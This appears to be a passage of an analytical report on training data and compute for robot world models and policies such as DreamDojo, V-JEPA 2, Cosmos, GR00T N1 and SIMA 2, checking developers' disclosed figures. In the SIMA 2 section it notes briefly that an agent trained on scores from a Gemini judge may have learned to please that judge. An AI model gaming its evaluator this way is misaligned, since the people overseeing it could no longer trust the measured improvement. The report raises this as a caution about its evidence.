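Once trained, the encoder can label any video with latent actions. The developers used these labels to train the world model to predict the coming frames from the present one and a series of latent actions. To adapt the model to a particular robot, they replaced the layer that takes actions as input and continued training on that robot's recordings and real commands. The latent actions therefore only prepare the model for this later training. A robot could not execute them as commands, and the method does not guarantee that they describe only what the person did, since a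 moving camera also changes the picture.

The developers considered estimating hand positions instead, as *EgoScale* does. They rejected this for the whole collection because hand-tracking software misses arm movements and walking, and works poorly when something hides the hands.

They also tested how much the latent actions helped, using PSNR, a measure in decibels that is higher when the predicted pixels are closer to those in the real video. With 829 hours of EgoDex video, ordinary prediction without actions gave 19.92 dB, slightly worse than using no human video (19.95). Latent actions raised the score to 20.34, and hand positions measured by a headset raised it to 20.47, so latent actions gave about three-quarters of the benefit of measured ones. The absolute gain from latent actions is small, roughly 9% less squared error in the pixels, and pixel accuracy is only one way to test a simulated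 world.

### What DreamDojo's 44,000 hours contributed

The full collection is 44,711 hours long. NVIDIA crowdsourced 43,827 of those hours in homes, factories, shops, schools and offices. Another 829 hours came from EgoDex, and 55 came from NVIDIA's laboratory, where people wore gloves and trackers.

In its main experiment on the data mixture, NVIDIA started from a Cosmos-Predict2.5 model, added each source in turn, and tested the predictions on four sets of robot video. One of these sets recreates activities from the crowdsourced video.

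| Human video used | Hours | PSNR on the laboratory activities | PSNR on the crowdsourced activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.576 | 18.274 |
| Laboratory | 55 | 20.913 | 18.621 |
| Laboratory and EgoDex | 884 | 20.972 | 18.706 |
| All three | 44,711 | 21.016 | 18.724 |

NVIDIA concludes that more diverse data consistently improves performance. PSNR did rise at every step, but the first 55 hours accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain on both sets. The last 43,827 hours added only 0.044 dB on one set and 0.018 dB on the other, and two other measures of image quality became slightly worse on the crowdsourced activities.

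The comparison may understate the benefit of the large dataset, because larger datasets may need longer training and each version trained for 50,000 steps, compared with 140,000 for the final models. In the final mixture, NVIDIA drew samples from the three sources in the ratio 1:2:10, so each laboratory hour appeared about 80 times as often as a crowdsourced hour.

NVIDIA also makes a claim about variety, advertising 2,000 times as many scenes as earlier robot datasets. It gets this figure by counting each of its 1,135,000 recordings as a separate scene, but the text gives "more than 9,869 unique scenes". By that lower figure, NVIDIA has about 17 times as many scenes as DROID, the robot dataset with the most scenes in its comparison.

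The same text gives 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects. These three numbers are the same as those for *EgoScale*, which used 20,854 hours of video, less than half as much. A larger collection would normally contain more places and objects. The developers probably carried over the counts from the smaller dataset as minimums, which would explain the words "more than".

### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of web video and 62 hours of robot data

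In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) left actions out of the first stage of training. They hid parts of each video and trained a model to predict an abstract description of the missing parts rather than their pixels. This lets the model ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

They name every source of this video, and all are public datasets. YT-Temporal-1B, a collection of YouTube videos, supplied most of it, 1.6 million hours according to a table and 1.4 million according to the text. HowTo100M, a set of tutorial videos, added 134,000 hours, and two smaller collections added fewer than 800 between them. Other researchers can try to assemble the same data, except for videos no longer on YouTube.

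The "over 1 million hours" in the paper's summary appears to describe the collection before filtering. Assran and colleagues cut the YouTube videos into 316 million scenes of at least 4 seconds. They grouped similar scenes and kept only the groups that resembled videos from four smaller datasets of human activity. This left 115 million scenes, or 36%. If these were of average length, they totaled between 500,000 and 600,000 hours.

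All four datasets used to select the training data also supplied tests of the finished model. The team excluded the test videos but chose training data that looked like them. A smaller model trained on the selected YouTube scenes scored 1.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained on the unfiltered collection.

The model was also trained on less video than the headline would lead readers to expect. Training took 252,000 steps with 3,072 samples per step, and a quarter of the samples were still images. Video samples lasted 4 seconds until the last 12,000 steps, when they lasted 16 seconds. That makes about 740,000 hours of video in total, counting repeats. YouTube supplied over 90% of the hours in the collection but under 19% of the training samples, or about 185,000 of the 740,000 hours. Kinetics supplied as many training hours from a collection of 614 hours, so its video was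 used about 300 times.

For the second stage, the team froze the video model and added a predictor with 300 million parameters. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public dataset of a remotely controlled robot arm. Each frame came with the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, and the change in these values from one frame to the next served as the action. The team still calls the videos "unlabeled", meaning that they did not use task descriptions or information about whether the robot succeeded.

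The predictor learns to predict the description of the next frame from the current frame, the state of the arm and an action. To control a robot, a person supplies an image of the goal. The software tries many sequences of actions in the model and looks for one whose predicted result is closest to that image. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues used this method to make arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects, with no training data from either laboratory. The 62 hours were enough to connect the model to one kind of arm, but this is not evidence that they would be enough for a different body.

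The team compared their model with an adapted version of Cosmos, which they describe as "trained on 20M hours of video". NVIDIA had reported training on clips selected from 20 million hours of video, so the team gave the size of the raw collection as the size of the training set.

### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind was once fairly open about its world models. In its 2024 paper on the original Genie, it reported that the model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on about 30,000 hours of video-game footage, selected from more than 200,000 hours. In its August 2025 launch post for Genie 3, the company gave the resolution, the frame rate and how long a generated world stays consistent, but not the model's size or the amount of training data. Runway's announcement of GWM-1 in December 2025 and World Labs' announcement of Marble in November 2025 also focused on what users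 could do with the models.

| Model | Training data disclosed | Parameters | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos (2025) | 20 million raw hours; about 100 million clips | 4–14 billion | Names of sources; most removal rates |
| Cosmos 3 (2026) | 3 billion source videos; 347.7 million clips; 61,300 hours with actions | 4, 16 and 64 billion | Names of the main video sources |
| DreamDojo (2026) | 44,711 hours, by source | 2 and 14 billion | A consistent count of scenes |
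| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Over 1 million hours, by named source | 1 billion, plus 300 million for robot control | Hours left after filtering |
| Genie 3 (launch post, 2025) | No amount | Not given | Sources, hours, filtering |
| GWM-1 (launch announcement, 2025) | No amount | Not given | Sources, hours, filtering |
| Marble (launch announcement, 2025) | No amount | Not given | Sources, hours, filtering |

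The last three rows cover only the launch announcements, and the companies may have disclosed more since. The announcements lack the details needed for the kind of checks that exposed the discrepancies in the NVIDIA and Meta figures. They also leave unclear where the footage came from, which has become a subject of legal dispute for AI developers. These omissions are not evidence that the companies used less or worse data than NVIDIA or Meta.

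## How should simulated and generated experience be counted?

The hours in the previous sections came from cameras and sensors that recorded each event once. Developers can also produce training experience by running many copies of a physics simulator, generating video with a world model, or converting recordings of people into movements for a robot. An "hour" can then mean an hour on the simulator's clock, an hour of generated video, an hour of human activity with estimated robot actions added, or the time people would have needed to record the same number of examples.

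### What a simulated year is

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it move, in small steps of time. In reinforcement learning, a policy controls the simulated robot and receives a score for what happens, and training gradually adjusts the policy to raise that score. Developers run thousands of copies of the simulation at once and add up the simulated time across all of them.

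*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, trained to copy human movements from motion capture, which records the positions of a performer's body. Each of 128 GPUs ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, or 524,288 in all. Each copy took 24 steps in each of 50,000 rounds of training. At a fiftieth of a second per step, that is 6 hours and 40 minutes of experience per copy. Together, the copies accumulated about 3.5 million hours, or 400 years, in a week of real time.

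The figure of more than 100 million frames in the paper's summary is the amount of motion capture. The training set is 611 hours long, or about 110 million frames at 50 frames a second. The simulated robots practised each hour of movement about 5,700 times on average. The team varied the friction and pushed the robots off balance, so the repetitions differ, but they add no new kinds of movement. The collection also includes a mirrored version of each clip, and if the 611 hours count both versions, people performed only about half of them. Outsiders can check part of this, since 288 hours of the motion capture are public.

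On a real G1, the controller followed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. Its simulated practice did not teach it to find and pick up objects. For that, the team recorded people operating the robot, between 200 and 3,900 times for each policy, and trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on the recordings. The VLA succeeded in 60% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task.

### Thirteen thousand years with one cube

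*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported a much larger total, "roughly 13 thousand years" of cumulative simulated experience. OpenAI used simulation alone to train a policy that turned the faces of a cube with one robot hand, while ordinary software worked out which turns to make. The experience built up over several months, during which the team changed the simulation, the training method and the network, so the total does not describe one fixed training run.

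The total of 13,000 simulated years is feasible. The team used 920 computers with 32 processor cores each, or 29,440 cores. If each core simulated one hand at real speed, together they would reach that total in a little over five months.

Training the cube policy took little computing by the standards of language models. Epoch AI estimates 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than half its figure for GPT-2, a language model from the same year, though the estimate may not include the physics calculations. The table compares the cube policy with OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2, and with the robot policy in *GR00T N1* (2025), which NVIDIA trained on 8,376 hours (slightly less than a year) of recorded and synthetic data.

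| System | Experience | Computing (FLOP) | FLOP per year of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand | 13,000 years | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| OpenAI Five | 40,000 years | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| GR00T N1 | 0.96 years | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ |

By this measure, a year of GR00T N1's data took about two million times as much computing as a year with the cube, mainly because GR00T N1 has 2.2 billion parameters and takes in camera images, while the cube policy was a small network that received positions and angles as numbers. NVIDIA also went through its data five or six times, but that explains very little of the gap.

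The number of simulated years is also a poor measure of how varied the training was. Akkaya and colleagues showed this with a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. They trained two policies with the same settings for almost exactly the same time, 13.8 days. For one policy, they chose by hand how much to vary features of the simulation such as friction and the size of the block. For the other, a program widened the variation whenever the policy performed well.

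In simulation, the two policies did about equally well, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes. On the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen variation averaged 2.7 successes over ten trials, and the one with automatic variation averaged 13.3. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the number of simulated years.

More training did help when the variation kept widening. A policy trained this way averaged 3.8 successful moves with the real cube after two weeks, and the best policy averaged 26.8 after months. Even the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in only two of ten trials. When it relied on cameras instead of sensors inside the cube, it completed none.

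### 780,000 trajectories from a few dozen demonstrations

In 2025, NVIDIA stated that it had generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. The claim appears in both *GR00T N1* and NVIDIA's *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025). Dividing 6,500 hours by 780,000 trajectories gives exactly 30 seconds per trajectory, and generating 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours is about 590 times faster than real time.

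NVIDIA probably calculated the 6,500 hours by assuming that a person needs 30 seconds to record a demonstration and multiplying that by 780,000 trajectories, rather than by adding up the trajectories' playing time. *GR00T N1* lists 1,743 hours of simulated data for pretraining and says that NVIDIA generated 540,000 demonstrations for that stage, an average of 11.6 seconds each. For all 780,000 to last 6,500 hours, the other 240,000 would have to average 71 seconds, about six times as long.

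NVIDIA's post says that trained operators take about a minute per trajectory. At that rate, the company could have announced its 780,000 generated trajectories as 13,000 hours of human demonstration. If each trajectory lasted 11.6 seconds, all of them would take about 2,500 hours to play, and generating them in 11 hours would be about 230 times real time. The number of trajectories is therefore more informative than the number of hours. The 11 hours also depends on how many computers NVIDIA used.

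NVIDIA produced the 540,000 from "a few dozen" demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a simulated robot with hand tracking. To make new demonstrations, a program called DexMimicGen cuts a recorded one into segments, each involving one object. When the object is in a new position, the program shifts the segment so that the hand follows the same path relative to the object, and fills in the movement between segments. It runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds.

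If "a few dozen" means 36, each demonstration produced 15,000 trajectories, and if each demonstration took a minute, people recorded for little more than half an hour in total. The trajectories cover 54 pairs of containers, such as moving an object from a plate to a basket, with objects in random positions and extra objects added as distractions. They therefore vary in what is on the table and where, but much less in how the hand approaches and grips an object.

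In the post, NVIDIA also says that adding synthetic data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. It doesn't name the tasks or say whether this was a gain of 40 percentage points or a relative gain, such as from 50% to 70%. *GR00T N1* makes a different comparison, in which the model beat an existing method, Diffusion Policy, by 30 points on a real humanoid. But the two differed in design and in all their pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic data.

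In the post's example, a robot arm learned to stack objects from 1,000 synthetic demonstrations and succeeded in 84% of 50 attempts. Those attempts also took place in simulation, and NVIDIA gives no score for a policy trained without the synthetic data.

### Generated video and converted recordings

NVIDIA also used generated video to train GR00T N1. It adapted a video model to 88 hours of its own teleoperation recordings, then gave it opening frames with new instructions, such as using the other hand or picking up a different object. The model produced about 300,000 videos of roughly ten seconds each, or 827 hours. Another AI model checked eight frames of each video to see whether the robot followed the instruction. A video model can show things that are hard to simulate, such as liquids, but it does not calculate forces, so a movement that looks right may be impossible for the robot.

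The videos contain no recorded actions either, so an hour of this data consists of predicted images and estimated actions. NVIDIA estimated the actions in two ways, with latent actions like those in *DreamDojo* and with a network that infers the robot's movements from pairs of frames.

The generated video also took a lot of computing to produce. Each second of video took two minutes on an L40 GPU, and the whole set took about 105,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining GR00T N1 took about 50,000 GPU-hours, though on faster H100 chips. For SONIC, one GPU-hour yielded about 160 hours of simulated experience, whereas each hour of generated video took 127 GPU-hours. Per hour of experience, generated video therefore took roughly 20,000 times as many GPU-hours, though the chips and tasks differ.

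NVIDIA does report tests with and without generated video. It adapted GR00T N1 to 24 simulated kitchen tasks, using 30, 100 or 300 demonstrations per task. Adding 3,000 generated videos per task raised average success by 4.2, 8.8 and 6.8 percentage points respectively. With 100 attempts per task, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. A program similar to DexMimicGen produced the kitchen demonstrations, although NVIDIA describes the models without generated video as trained only on "real-world trajectories". The test therefore measures how much generated video adds to another kind of synthetic data.

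On the real humanoid, the success rate across eight tasks was 5.8 percentage points higher with generated video. NVIDIA made about ten attempts per task with each model, so the gain amounts to fewer than five extra successes in about 80 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* reports a similar time saving from generated data. According to its AI-written summary, the company developed the next model, GR00T N1.5, in 36 hours instead of nearly three months of "manual data collection". The 36 hours probably cover producing the data, not designing and training the model, since the comparison is with data collection.

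Converting recordings of people does not create more hours in this way. GR00T N1's training data includes 2,517 hours of human video, to which NVIDIA added latent actions. For SONIC, software mapped the performers' movements onto the robot's joints. The team discarded movements the robot could not perform in the simulation, such as climbing stairs, which reduced about 700 hours to 611. A developer could convert the same recordings for ten different robots and report ten times as many robot hours without recording any more human movement.

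### Simulations rebuilt from real tasks

World Labs, the company behind the world model Marble, bases its simulations on real tasks. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how it captures the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, and reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. The company then varies the lighting, clutter, physical properties, camera position and starting state to make thousands of versions.

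World Labs says that robots learn complex tasks this way with "zero real-world training data". This can be true of the policy if it practises only in simulation, but the simulation depends on recordings from the real world. The useful figures would be how many real tasks and demonstrations the company captured. Readers cannot convert "thousands of variations" of one task into hours or compare them with thousands of different tasks.

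In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects this general approach to win. Vedder argues that language models improved with scale partly because almost every new web page contained something new, and that robot developers have no similar supply of new data. In Vedder's view, robots that learn only by imitation are unreliable, and people cannot keep correcting them by hand for every new task. Reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the task would let a robot practise without that help. Vedder specifies traditional physics simulation, and argues largely by analogy with language models rather than by comparing robots trained each way.

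### Agents in generated worlds

An agent can also practise inside a world model. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it "purely in research and video game environments", mostly on recordings of people playing. As an informal test, DeepMind placed the agent in realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way to particular places without having learned to do so in generated worlds.

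The gameplay training made a large difference. Two ordinary Gemini models without it completed 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks, while SIMA 2 came close to human players in many games. This is evidence of the value of human recordings made in simulated worlds, but not of experience that an AI system generates by itself.

DeepMind tested that separately in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had left out of the original training. SIMA 2 attempted a fixed set of tasks, a Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. After several rounds, it passed the success mark of 50 across the set and approached the scores of human players. Gemini's scores both guided the training and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. DeepMind had adjusted the scoring instructions to match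 human preferences, but only on a small set of examples.

DeepMind also reports that SIMA 2 improved itself inside Genie 3 worlds. In these worlds the agent interacts with video that Genie 3 predicts, so it also learns from any mistakes in the prediction as if they were correct. Genie 3 responds in real time, so collecting a thousand years of this experience in one year would take a thousand copies running at once.

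## How much computing do these models take?

Developers of robot policies and world models seldom publish the total computing used in training. They more often give the size of the model and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the length of the run. An outsider can roughly estimate the total from either pair, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). When a developer gives both pairs, the two estimates should roughly agree.

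### Estimating from parameters and tokens

The usual rule for neural networks of the kind behind most of these models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network. It spends about 2 FLOP per parameter finding how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and another 2 finding how to change the parameter itself. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

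### Estimating from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data, its own memory or other chips.

Suppose a developer pretrains a policy on 48 H800 GPUs for four days, a realistic amount for a one-billion-parameter robot model in 2026. That is 4,608 GPU-hours, or 16.6 million GPU-seconds. An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in BF16, a common number format for training. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

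The 40% is an assumption and may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, which would give 2.5 to 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same run. It also assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the four days would cost about $7,000 to $14,000.

### What a million hours of video requires

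A reader can use both formulas to convert hours of video into chip time. The number of tokens per hour depends heavily on the resolution. The tokenizer in *Cosmos 3* turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames into one token. The table uses that rate for widescreen video at 24 frames a second. It assumes that a model with 2 billion parameters is trained on a million hours of video in one pass, on H100 GPUs at 40% utilisation. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800.

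| Resolution | Tokens per second of video | Tokens in a million hours | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256p | 360 | 1.3 trillion | 1.6 × 10²² | 11,000 |
| 480p | 2,340 | 8.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 71,000 |
| 720p | 5,400 | 19.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 164,000 |

A company with 1,000 of these GPUs would need between 11 hours and a week, and could cut the time further by using fewer frames per second. The computing required is therefore no reason to doubt a claim like Dyna's million hours. A published FLOP figure would not do much to confirm the claim either, because the same hours can require 15 times as much computing at one resolution as at another.

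### Frozen parts and inherited backbones

The factor of 6 applies only to parameters that change during training. Robot developers often freeze part of a model, usually the vision-language backbone, to preserve what it has already learned. Each frozen parameter still requires about 2 FLOP per token, because the backbone has to process the input. This rises to about 4 if the error signal has to pass back through the backbone to reach trainable parameters.

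Frozen parts of a model can account for most of the computing used in training. If a developer trains a one-billion-parameter action model on the output of a frozen four-billion-parameter backbone, and both process the same tokens, the action model takes 6 billion FLOP per token and the backbone takes 8 billion. An estimate based on chip time includes both, while one based only on the trainable parameters would miss more than half of the total.

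Neither method includes the backbone's original training, which somebody else may have paid for. If the four-billion-parameter backbone had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would have taken 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 36 times as much as the four-day run on 48 chips.

If a model's parameters affect the robot's actions, Epoch AI counts all the training those parameters received. For example, its figure for Google DeepMind's RT-2 includes the training of the vision-language model PaLI-X and of two earlier models that went into PaLI-X. Epoch leaves out computing used to run simulations or generate training data, so GR00T N1's total does not include the Cosmos models that supplied data for it.

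Counting the computing used to train the backbone makes a large difference for NVIDIA's robot policies. Epoch puts GR00T N1.5 at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but only about 10²³ of that was training specific to robotics. For GR00T N1, the reported 50,000 H100 GPU-hours come to 7.1 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation, about half of Epoch's 1.4 × 10²³. The backbone probably accounts for most of the rest. The smaller figures estimate the computing NVIDIA used for robotics training, while the larger ones also include the earlier training that the robot's abilities depend on.

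### Robot models and frontier models

Epoch found that the largest robot manipulation models typically used about 1% as much computing as the largest AI models in other fields. The table gives its estimates for several models from 2025, next to the largest language model in its data at the time.

| Model | Developer | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
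| Helix | Figure AI | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.03% |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| Cosmos 7B, adapted to a robot arm | NVIDIA and Meta | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Every robot model in the table is well below 1%. Epoch's figure comes from comparing two trend lines rather than individual models. Epoch estimated the compute of 26 manipulation models that their developers had tested on real robots, and kept the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they came out. It fitted one line to those 14 and another to the largest AI models of all kinds. In August 2025 the robot line was at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the other line but above every 2025 robot model in the data.

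Two Google systems from 2022, PaLM-SayCan and Inner Monologue, help explain why the trend line is so high. Both used PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and Epoch counts all of PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP towards each. Epoch calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier. The trend is also uncertain, since the 90% interval for August 2025 extends up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5% of the frontier line. GR00T N1.5, at about 0.25% of the frontier line, is a better guide to how much computing a large robot policy used in 2025.

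Epoch argues that developers could have used more computing if it had helped, because many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train much larger models. It suggests that a shortage of robot data and limits on hardware are holding back progress, and that capabilities could improve quickly if those limits eased. For the data shortage, Epoch relies on the opinions of robotics experts, given publicly and in private correspondence, not on the compute figures.

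### A 2026 example: Cosmos 3

Epoch's series stops in August 2025, but *Cosmos 3* gives enough detail to estimate a 2026 model by both methods. Each Cosmos 3 model contains a "reasoner" network that interprets text and images and a "generator" network of equal size that produces video, sound and actions. Cosmos3-Super has 64 billion parameters, 32 billion in each network. NVIDIA froze the reasoner during generator pretraining, which used 17.86 trillion tokens, so N is 32 billion and the formula gives 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 64 billion parameters would double the estimate.

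NVIDIA also reports that each GB200 GPU processed 7.57 million tokens an hour during training and performed 673 trillion FLOP per second, a utilisation of 30%. At those rates, processing 17.86 trillion tokens takes 2.36 million GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds more than the first estimate.

The difference probably comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same clip. The factor of 6 leaves this out. When every token attends to the whole clip, training adds roughly

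12 × layers × attention width × tokens in the clip

Attention also uses FLOP for each token. This is often a minor correction for short texts, but a video clip can contain tens of thousands of tokens. Cosmos3-Super has 64 layers and an attention width of 8,192, so clips of about 20,000 tokens would account for the whole difference. For the smaller Cosmos3-Nano, which has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, the figure is about 24,000 tokens. These lengths correspond to about nine and ten seconds of video at 480p. NVIDIA trained on clips of up to 400 frames at that resolution, or about 17 seconds, so the explanation is plausible for both models.

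The number of chips is less clear. The text says that NVIDIA trained Cosmos3-Super on 2,048 GPUs, but the caption to the table of training speeds gives 4,096. This doesn't affect the estimate above, which uses the speed of each GPU, but the higher number would shorten the run from 48 days to 24. An outsider who estimated the computing from only the number of chips and days could be wrong by a factor of two.

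Nano is the better comparison with Epoch's robot models, since NVIDIA turned it into a policy for a robot arm. Its pretraining took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the reported speeds. A second stage of 2.4 trillion tokens, which introduced actions, raises the total to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ if it ran at the same speed. That is five times Epoch's figure for GR00T N1.5 and more than any robot model in Epoch's series.

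Under Epoch's rule the total would be higher still, because NVIDIA started from Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model. *Cosmos 3* doesn't report how much computing Qwen3-VL took. NVIDIA's further training of the reasoner adds no more than about 1% to Nano's total, since it used 22 million samples twice, with at most 16,000 tokens in a sequence.

### Could NVIDIA have trained on 9,000 trillion tokens?

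NVIDIA said in its launch post that it had pretrained the first Cosmos models on 9,000 trillion tokens, the largest number in this field. The same arithmetic can test this claim. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA trained all the world models in the paper on a cluster of 10,000 H100 GPUs over three months.

Ninety days on 10,000 GPUs is 21.6 million GPU-hours, or 7.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 4.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so the cluster could have processed about 730 trillion tokens, a twelfth of the announced figure.

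Changing the assumptions does not close the gap. The smallest Cosmos world model had 4 billion parameters. If NVIDIA had used the entire cluster to train only that model for three months, with every chip at its full BF16 speed, it would have processed about 3,200 trillion tokens, little more than a third of 9,000 trillion. More realistic assumptions widen the gap. Including attention over full-length clips of 56,320 tokens reduces the 730 trillion to about 260 trillion, and the 23% to 30% utilisation that NVIDIA later reported for Cosmos 3 would reduce it further.

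Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 trillion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for training the language model Grok 3. On NVIDIA's cluster, the training would take about three years.

The training data doesn't fit the figure either. Even if each of the roughly 100 million pretraining clips lasted the maximum of one minute, they would contain only about 67 trillion tokens at the rate the diffusion models use for 720p video. The model would have had to train on them more than 130 times to match the figure.

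Epoch's estimate for the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is much easier to reconcile with the paper. It corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens, close to the 31 trillion that NVIDIA later reported for Cosmos3-Nano. The estimate is only 1/22 of the cluster's capacity, but NVIDIA trained several models. The four base models have 37 billion parameters in total. If computing was proportional to size, training all four would have taken about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a quarter of the cluster's capacity.

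The rest could have gone to the models derived from those four, to experiments and failed runs, or to idle time. A quarter would not be unusually low, since Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and, over slightly later periods, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

There are several ways to explain the 9,000 trillion:

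- **Repeated passes or several models.** NVIDIA might have added up every token that every model processed. The cluster's capacity rules this out, because it limits the total for all models and all passes together.
- **A slip in the units.** Nine trillion tokens would be easy to process, and would mean an average of about eight seconds per clip. But 9 trillion tokens could not cover the 20 million hours that the launch post mentions in the same sentence, unless the video was at very low resolution.
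- **A count of the raw collection.** NVIDIA might have worked out how many tokens the 20 million hours would produce before any filtering.

NVIDIA's figure of 9,000 trillion tokens most likely counts the raw collection of 20 million hours of video. The tokenizer for the diffusion models turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels over eight frames into one token. Before the model merges these tokens in groups of four, full high-definition video at 30 frames a second would produce 121,500 a second. That comes to 8,750 trillion for 20 million hours, which NVIDIA could have rounded to 9,000 trillion. The match could still be a coincidence, since the raw videos ranged from 720p to 4K and NVIDIA doesn't give an average resolution.

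If this explanation is right, NVIDIA probably calculated the total without converting all the video into tokens. A related NVIDIA tokenizer takes about 35 milliseconds per frame of 720p video on an older A100 GPU. At that speed, converting 20 million hours of video at 30 frames a second would take 21 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the cluster provided in three months. If NVIDIA didn't convert all the video, the total would measure how much it had collected, and the claim that the models were trained on all of it would be false.

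### How far off can outside estimates be?

The Cosmos result is secure because the gap is so large. A twofold gap would prove little, since ordinary assumptions can produce one. Assuming 40% utilisation for a run that achieved 23% overstates its computing by about 70%. A developer may also train in FP8, a less precise but faster number format, for which Denain and Wu use an H800 peak of 1.51 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 50% higher than for BF16.

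The computing used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts instead of updating the model. Denain and Wu assume chip utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text of their article but 1% to 10% in its appendix. For video models, the amount of data is often the main unknown. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the cost of training MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 is $5 million to $51 million.

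Many developers of robot models disclose too little for a useful estimate of compute. Epoch could not clearly estimate the compute of most of the works it considered to within a factor of about 30, and it left out many of them, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Its 1% figure therefore covers only developers who publish enough to be counted. Epoch searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger runs, but a company could have kept one secret.

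An accurate estimate of pretraining compute can also leave out much of the total. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* says that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data, to train models to imitate other models and for reinforcement learning. Robot developers do some of this too. NVIDIA, for example, generated video to train GR00T N1.

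In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Claude uses. McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

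Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate how wrong a particular estimate was. It also said only "most", so its largest models could exceed 10²⁶. The same correction may not apply to other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

The disclosure affects comparisons with robot models. The policy built on Cosmos3-Nano used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the model it started from, which is at least 3% of the total for any Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. By that comparison, the gap between robot models and leading language models in 2026 was smaller than Epoch's 1% figure suggests.

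## Do the reported scaling laws show what they are said to show?

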